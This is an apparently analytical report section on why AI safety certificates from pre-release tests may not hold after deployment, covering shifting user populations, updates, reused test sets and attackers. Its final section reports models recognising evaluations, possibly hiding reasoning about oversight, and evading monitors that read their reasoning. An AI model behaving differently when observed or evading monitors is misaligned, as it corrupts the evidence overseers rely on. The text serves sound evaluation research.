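Even in the first case, reweighting can give a very imprecise answer. Suppose the failure rates in the health example came from two failures in 1,000 general questions and four in 100 questions about combining medicines. The 95% confidence interval for the second group runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. This uncertainty hardly matters while those questions make up a tenth of use, but when they make up half, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.3%. The evaluators tested few of these questions because few people were asking them, so their evidence is weakest for the group that has grown.

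Evaluators can use the same calculation to check whether a change came from the users or the system. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, found that some of the chatbots' responses shifted over four weeks. The researchers recalculated each week's rates with the mix of users' emotional states kept as it was in week 1. One kind of response still fell by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as without the adjustment, which suggests that a change in the mix of states did not cause the fall. They caution that people may have confided more deeply within each state, and reweighting the states would not detect that.

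### Uses that no test covered

New features create new uses. After OpenAI released a new version of its image tool in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involved creating, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8%. Between November and February, Anthropic saw automated sales outreach and automated trading and market monitoring each at least double their share of the traffic from developers who build Claude into their own software. A failure in trading or market monitoring can lose money before anyone reads an answer.

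A use with no test cases has a share of total use but no measured failure rate, so one term in the sum is missing. Evaluators can only calculate limits on the overall rate. If the tested uses fail 0.58% of the time on average and an untested use makes up 5% of the total, the overall rate lies between 0.55%, if the new use never fails, and 5.55%, if it always does. The upper limit passes the 2% tolerance once untested use exceeds about 1.4% of the total. Above that, any claim about the whole population depends on an assumption about untested cases.

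New tasks may be rarer than this suggests. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. But the risk of a familiar task can change when people do it differently. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. A list of tasks would count both as the same task, but the person using Claude Code had far fewer chances to notice a mistake.

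### When people change because of the system

People may also behave differently because the system exists. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. The paper instead writes D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with settings θ, so a different model would produce different data.

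Two of the same researchers, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the risk of a model after its release into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the model that was in use when the evaluators collected their data. The first term is the new model's risk on those data, which a validation study can measure. The bracket is the change in risk caused by people's reaction to the new model, and it stays unknown until release. In the health example, suppose people hear that the chatbot has passed a safety test and start asking it about combining medicines, until these questions make up half of its use. The first term is 0.58% and the bracket adds 1.52 percentage points. The bracket can also be negative, for instance if users learn which questions to avoid.

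Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that we cannot, in general, use current data to predict how any other model would perform once deployed. This is true if nothing limits how strongly people react to a model. Perdomo and colleagues therefore assume a limit on sensitivity, so a small change to the model can change the data only slightly. Evaluators who rely on an old test after a release make a similar assumption, which they could check by comparing the mix of users and uses before and after earlier releases.

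Repeated correction of a model may never settle if the data react strongly to its release. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model and its release then shifts the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if this reaction is weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved. They also give a toy example in which retraining never converges. The outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so each retraining reverses the previous prediction.

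A chatbot could similarly gain and lose a safety certificate repeatedly if the certificate is based on an average failure rate. Suppose people ask the chatbot about combining medicines only while it is certified. Their questions then make up half of its use, the failure rate is 2.1%, and the chatbot loses its certificate. When they stop asking, the rate drops to 0.58% and the chatbot qualifies again.

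Early users may also be poor guides to later ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) examines what an app's existing users can reveal about potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the existing users' data but is wrong about the wider population.

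Anthropic's data show a milder version of this. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. These figures rely on Claude's own judgment of which conversations succeeded. The longer-standing users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who had poor results may have left. Either way, a checkpoint that drew its cases from long-standing users would probably overestimate how well the system works for newcomers.

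Experience can also increase risk. In another Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. If people check a system less as they come to trust it, more of its mistakes will do harm, even if it doesn't make mistakes more often.

### People who look for failures

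A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often a system will fail when people want it to fail. Suppose one ordinary request in 10,000 leads to a dangerous answer. A million such requests would produce about 100 dangerous answers. If someone finds a wording that always gets a dangerous answer, and 1% of the million requests use it while the rest stay ordinary, the same system would produce about 10,100.

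Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic behaviour, in which people adapt to a decision rule to gain an advantage, as a special case of performative prediction. Testers who imitate attackers can estimate how often known attacks succeed, as they did for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Evaluators could include that estimate in the weighted sum, but it would become outdated as soon as somebody found a better method. The sum is also the wrong measure for the worst harms, because even one successful attack may be too many, however small the attackers' share of use.

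### Groups that nobody can recognise

An access rule can define a group only if someone can tell who belongs to it. A hospital usually has a patient's age and diagnosis on record, but the operator of a public chatbot often knows neither. OpenAI does not collect users' gender but guesses it from their first names. It leaves out names that aren't typically masculine or feminine, and drops a country from this analysis when it can't classify at least half of the active users' names. Its age figures come only from users who reported their age, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Such estimates may be good enough to follow a trend, but they are a weak basis for deciding what one person may do, as the age limits on chatbots showed.

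A mixed group can look uniform if nobody records the relevant trait. Suppose another chatbot gives advice about painkillers but never asks about kidney disease. It fails for 10% of users who have the disease and 0.5% of those who don't. When people with kidney disease make up 5% of users, the overall failure rate is about 1%. If their share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 2.4%. Monitoring the topic, language and number of conversations would not reveal this change, and reweighting the old test cases can't correct for it because they don't show who had kidney disease.

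The developer could have the chatbot ask about kidney disease before it recommends a dose. This would record a trait that is otherwise hidden, although some people won't know the answer or will give a false one. Otherwise, the developer has to restrict advice about painkillers for everyone, including the large majority whom the chatbot serves well, or improve the chatbot until it is safe for people with kidney disease too. Drug companies face the same choice. Doctors can restrict gefitinib to patients with the EGFR mutation only because a laboratory test can detect it.

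### Drug populations also change

An advocate of the trial model can reply that doctors have never limited a drug to the population in which it was tested. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21% of US use of 160 common drugs was for purposes the regulator had not approved, and that about 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

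Patients who take a drug for its approved purpose may also differ from those in the trials. In *External validity of randomised controlled trials in asthma* (2007), Travers and colleagues checked a random sample of people with asthma against the entry criteria of 17 major trials. Four percent of them would have been eligible for the median trial.

Approving a drug or publishing a trial of it can change who takes it, and so change the population to which the trial's result is applied. In 1999, the RALES trial showed that spironolactone reduced deaths in severe heart failure. Juurlink and colleagues (2004) followed older heart failure patients in Ontario who were already taking a common type of blood pressure drug. Spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 in late 2001, and hospital admissions for dangerously high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000.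 Many of these patients were older than those in the trial, and their doctors may have monitored them less closely.

Both drugs and AI systems can gain new uses and see known groups of users grow or shrink, but this happens to a much greater degree with AI systems. Coursework's share of Claude.ai conversations fell by more than a third in three months, whereas the change in spironolactone use took years. A drug also has a limited number of plausible uses, and a doctor normally considers each patient and writes down a diagnosis, while nobody does this for the users of a public chatbot. An AI system that only hospital staff can use is much closer to a drug in this respect.

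Deliberate attacks make validating an AI system different from running a medical trial, more in kind than in degree. The nearest medical parallel is bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic, but resistance usually takes years to spread, while a prompt that defeats a safeguard can circulate online within hours.

The reply also supports the trial model less than it first appears to. It shows that medicine tolerates a good deal of use outside the evidence, and such use can harm patients. Eguale and colleagues (2016) studied adults in primary care in Quebec and found that off-label use led to adverse events at a 44% higher rate than approved use, after adjustment for other differences. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, they found no clear increase. The added risk therefore came mainly from use without strong evidence, which the label alone did not prevent.

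### Certifying each group separately

The simplest protection against a changing mix is to certify each group separately rather than certify the average. If every group has a failure rate of 2% or less, no mixture of those groups can exceed 2%. In the health example, the evaluators would certify the chatbot for general questions and send questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. It would then not matter whether those questions were 10% or 50% of the total, so the certificate would not depend on a mix that certification itself could change.

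Separate certificates need many more test cases, as the four-clinic example showed, and they protect only against changes in the mix of groups that the evaluators named. A group's own failure rate can still rise if the people in it change or start to rely on the system differently. A certificate should therefore state what its test cases covered and, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for randomised studies, what further evidence would extend it.

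### Monitoring the mix

Developers can track the mix of uses with little effort because a classifier can sort conversations by topic without judging the answers. With a random sample of 10,000 conversations, they could estimate a 10% share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Comparisons over time need to allow for regular cycles. For example, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

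Outsiders can't easily do this monitoring. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most data on real use and that public datasets lean towards casual conversations. In the pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data for them. This lets outsiders influence which questions are studied, but they still depend on the company for access.

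Published data also have gaps. OpenAI's figures leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study, collected the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median age was 25 in India and 32 in Brazil, so even data on the same product need care when applied to another country. Neither dataset includes people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

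### Letting a certificate lapse

Monitoring is more useful if a specified amount of change has a consequence. For example, a certificate could lapse when the mix of users and uses has moved a set distance from the mix in the test. Evaluators could measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Shao and colleagues use to limit how far a trial's population moves. But this measure ignores risk. If recipe requests and medicine questions were equally common in the test, it would give the same weight to equal growth in either.

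It would be better to base the limit on the failure rates and their uncertainty. In the health example, the best estimates imply that questions about combining medicines could reach 47% of use before the overall failure rate exceeds 2%. With the upper ends of the two confidence intervals, 0.7% and 9.9%, the limit falls to about 14%. The certificate should therefore lapse if these questions rise from 10% to 14% of use. If the evaluators had tested 1,000 of these questions and found 40 failures, the limit would be about 27%, so a larger test of the risky group keeps the certificate valid through a larger change in use.

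The classifier's errors matter when the margins are this narrow. If it detects 90% of questions about combining medicines and wrongly includes 5% of the others, the measured share will be 13.5% when the true share is 10%. If evaluators know the error rates, they can correct for this the same way they would for an AI judge's errors.

A lapse need not end people's access to the system. The developer could add human checks for the group that has grown and test the system on more of that group's questions, while the system continues to answer general questions as before. As with the rule for dropping a group, the certificate should state the limit in advance, and an independent body should check the figures.

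### Treating unclassified use as a group

Some conversations will not fit any category in the test. If evaluators force each one into the nearest category, they give new uses a failure rate measured on other uses. If they keep these conversations in a separate group, they can notice new uses, and growth in that group is an early sign that the test is out of date.

The group starts without a certificate, so the system should handle it more cautiously, for example by refusing to take actions that can't be undone. Evaluators can then grade a random sample of the group's conversations. As for any single group at a 2% tolerance, 149 cases without a failure would be enough for a one-off test, but the result would soon go out of date because the group consists of whatever people have only just begun to do. If a recognisable use appears, such as ordering medicines, the evaluators should give it its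 own category and test. This doesn't cover hidden traits or attackers who disguise a dangerous request as an ordinary one, since the classifier will put both into a familiar group.

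## What if the system itself changes between checkpoints?

A drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial, so investigators can combine results from stages 1 and 2. But an AI developer may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools before the next checkpoint, and the results from the two stages then come from different systems.

A combination test won't reveal the problem. Suppose version 1 of the medication chatbot fails 1 of 400 cases at a clinic, and version 2 fails 8 of 400, exactly the 2% tolerance. On its own, version 2 has a p-value of 0.59, far too high to certify it. But with equal weights, the two stages give a combined z of 1.79, above the 1.645 needed at the 5% level. This result rejects only the hypothesis that both versions are unsafe. It shows that at least one version is acceptable, probably version 1, which is no longer in use.

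### Which evidence carries over

An organisation may not know that a system it uses has changed. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a supplier may release a new model, or someone may update the documents an assistant draws its answers from, without any visible change to the product's code.

Small changes to a system can greatly affect its test results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological misuse tests of several variants of OpenAI's latest flagship model, which shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. With the outer safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Less than two weeks after the testers first received access, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A result about the model's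 knowledge would probably carry over between these variants, but the refusal rate did not.

Unlike drug investigators, evaluators of AI systems can rerun the old cases on the new version. If they rerun 400 questions and 370 answers are unchanged, they need to mark only the other 30 to have a full test of the new version. This doesn't work for long conversations, because each user message depended on the old version's last reply.

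| Change | Old evidence that still counts | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New servers, with identical answers on a rerun | Cases and results | None beyond the rerun |
| Rewritten instructions | Cases, and results for unchanged answers | Marks for the changed answers |
| New underlying model | Cases | Marks for nearly all answers |
| New tool for ordering medicines | Cases, and results for unchanged answers | Cases in which the system places orders |
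| Training on the test cases | None | New cases |

If evaluators can't rerun the tests, they can give the old results less weight, as they might when borrowing evidence from another clinic. Doing so carries the same risk to the error rate.

The definition of a failure can change too. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Later studies found that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Evaluators could relabel old cases under the new definition, but only if the records contain the measurements it requires.

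### Updates that are each "not much worse"

A developer who updates a system every month may want to show only that each version is about as good as the one before. In a non-inferiority test, a new version passes if the evidence shows that it is not worse by more than a set margin. Suppose a chatbot fails 0.5% of the time and the margin is 0.3 percentage points. If each of six updates raises the failure rate by the full margin, the rate reaches 2.3%, which is above the tolerance, even though every update passed.

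Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term they first used for series of drug trials in which each trial compares a new drug with the last one to pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) argues that the risk is greater for software because updates are fast and easy to release.

They simulated diagnostic software under several approval policies. A new version was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and neither fell by more than 5 points. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched each time. Each change was acceptable on its own, but every two changes lowered both measures by 1.25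 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
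| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the proposed versions got steadily worse, sensitivity fell by about 7 points if each was compared with the latest version. Comparing each with the first version prevented that, but in the other simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained.

The policy in the last row did well in both. It requires each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and the tests share an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again after a fixed period (15 rounds in the simulations). This limits the expected number of bad approvals in any such period to 0.2.

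It also delays good updates. When every proposed version was a real improvement of 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this policy, 77.1% when proposed versions were compared with the latest version, and 79.0% when the manufacturer released everything. Because the budget renews, bad approvals can still accumulate over many years. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy in between.

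A fixed tolerance gives some protection against bio-creep if evaluators test every version against it. A chatbot's failure rate could still rise from 0.5% to just under 2%. Evaluators also have to test each certified group separately. An update might cut failures from 1% to 0.5% for 95% of users and raise them from 1% to 4% for everyone else. The overall rate would fall to about 0.7%, but the smaller group would no longer qualify for certification.

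These policies assume that the population stays the same. If the mix of patients changes but the ranking of the versions does not, Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend a combination test across periods. If the ranking itself keeps changing, even defining a bad approval is difficult. In a simulation of that case, the policy with the error budget averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the software had never been updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examines how to design approval policies for populations that shift.

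### Testing every update on the same cases

Expert-marked cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them for each update. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated what can go wrong, starting with a model that no update could improve. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each change passed an uncorrected test at the 10% level. Whenever one passed, the developer made further changes in the same direction.

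In 75% of runs, at least one worse model passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Keeping the scores secret is therefore not enough, because a developer can also learn the quirks of a test set from a series of yes-or-no answers.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues correct for this as follows:

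1. The developer learns only whether each update passed.
2. The evaluators count every test that the developer could have reached. The choice of each update may depend on all the earlier answers, so there is one possible first test, two possible second tests, four possible third tests and so on. Fifteen updates give 32,767 possible tests.
3. They divide the permitted error, 10% in the simulations, among these possible tests before the first one. They can give larger shares to the tests they consider most likely.
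4. When an update passes, its share of the error moves to later tests.

The last step follows the same logic as the Holm procedure and makes a large difference. Without it, an equal split allows an error of only about 0.0003% for each test.

Two refinements make good updates more likely to pass. One accounts for the tendency of successive, similar versions to fail on the same cases. The other requires the developer to write down beforehand exactly how it would produce each update, including the data and settings. The actual updates may depart from this plan, but the closer they stay to it, the smaller the correction.

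In a second simulation, the developer retrained a model on new data and could submit up to 15 updates to a test set of 800 cases. An average of two updates passed under the equal split. Moving the error along raised this to 4.5, allowing for similarity to 5, and using the developer's plan to 5.5. The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the equal split.

The ranking was the same on intensive care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The test set had 500 admissions, which a hospital could realistically collect. The procedures differed less here because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

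This correction deals with what developers learn from the test set, but it can't keep the test set up to date when the mix of questions changes.

### Trials of systems that keep changing

Both approaches so far treat an update as an event that someone has to approve. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) instead propose letting the system change continuously during a trial. Their approach, which they call dynamic deployment, tests the whole system, including its users, its screens and the means of updating it. A hospital would train, use and monitor the system at the same time, drawing on patient outcomes, expert reviews and user feedback.

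The permitted changes could be large, such as retraining the model, switching to another supplier's model, automatically rewriting the model's instructions, adding or removing safeguards, or giving it new tools.

The best argument from critics of freezing the model is that the system still changes, because the people who use it change their habits. They also point to how little testing the present approach has produced. By 2024, a systematic count had found only 86 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine worldwide.

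As a precedent, Rosenthal and colleagues cite early-stage drug trials in which an algorithm uses each result to decide which treatment the next patients receive. A dynamic deployment differs from those trials because the treatment itself changes. In the drug trials, only the allocation changes. A given dose of a drug stays the same throughout the trial, and the investigators fix the algorithm before they start.

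Investigators could still meet the prespecification requirement by fixing the rule for updating the system instead of the version. For example, a hospital might commit to retraining the model every month on the previous month's confirmed cases and releasing the result only if it passes a stated test. A plan that lets staff switch suppliers or remove a safeguard whenever feedback seems to favour the change gives them too much discretion. The FDA's change control plans, which Rosenthal and colleagues welcome, are much closer to the monthly rule.

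With a fixed rule and a randomised control group, the trial would fairly test the updating programme as a whole, but its result would be an average over all the versions that patients encountered. Suppose four successive versions each serve a quarter of the patients, with failure rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 4%. The average of 1.75% is within a 2% tolerance, but the hospital is left with the last version, which fails 4% of the time. The hospital would need to test that version separately before certifying it.

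Rosenthal and colleagues also want to use the same performance measures to guide updates and monitor safety. This can recreate the problem of the reused test set. If a hospital retrains a system to raise patients' satisfaction scores, those scores become weaker evidence that it gives safe advice. One remedy is to evaluate each version only on patients who arrive after its release, and to add their records to the training data after that evaluation. Safety measures not used in training would provide a further check.

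They concede that dynamic deployment does not suit every use. Tasks with a predictable structure, such as reading medical images, benefit less from it. For surgical robots and fully autonomous systems, the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is studying it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the behaviour an urgent sign that its test scenarios had to become more realistic.

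Training can make such reasoning more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a period of training meant to improve the abilities of the model o3, before any safety training. The share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, although broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test.

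In one scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after later safety training, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have improved, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that SecureBio tested. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz expects future models in the series to recognise every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. This prediction goes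 further than the finding, which is that visible signs of recognition increased.

Recognition weakens the inference from a checkpoint to ordinary use because it biases the measured failure rate. Let g be the share of test cases that the model recognises, r₁ its failure rate on those cases and r₂ its failure rate on the rest:

Measured failure rate = g·r₁ + (1 − g)·r₂

Suppose a model's failure rate is 0.2% when it recognises that it is being tested (r₁) and 3% when it doesn't (r₂). If it recognises half of the test cases, its measured failure rate is 1.6%, and it will pass a large enough test with a 2% tolerance. In ordinary use, it will still fail 3% of the time. More test cases of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty around 1.6% without moving the estimate closer to 3%.

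The bias can also distort comparisons between versions. If the next version recognises 90% of the cases and is otherwise identical, its measured rate falls to 0.48%. The evaluators would see a threefold improvement where there was none, and the update would easily pass a non-inferiority test.

People behave differently under observation too, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Patients in a trial may take their tablets more regularly because a nurse counts them, and doctors may follow the trial's instructions more closely than they would ordinary guidelines. A drug can then look better in the trial than in everyday care. But investigators watch both arms equally, so much of the change in behaviour cancels out when the arms are compared. An AI system's failure rate, by contrast, is measured without a control arm. Using the previous version as a control would help only if both versions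 recognised tests equally often and reacted to them in the same way.

The problem is smaller for some systems and tests than for others. Software that only classifies photographs of the retina can't reason about whether it is being tested. An everyday question about medicines also gives a chatbot fewer clues that it is in a test than an invented dilemma about sabotage does. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of the model's turns.

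Evaluators can therefore reduce the bias by taking their cases from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as an earlier model. The card warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The most direct check is to grade a random sample of conversations after release. In the example above, 1,000 ordinary conversations would contain about 30 failures, enough to show at the 5% level that the true failure rate is above 2%. If the sample and checkpoint results differ by this much on the same kinds of request, the evaluators should rely on the sample and withdraw the certificate.
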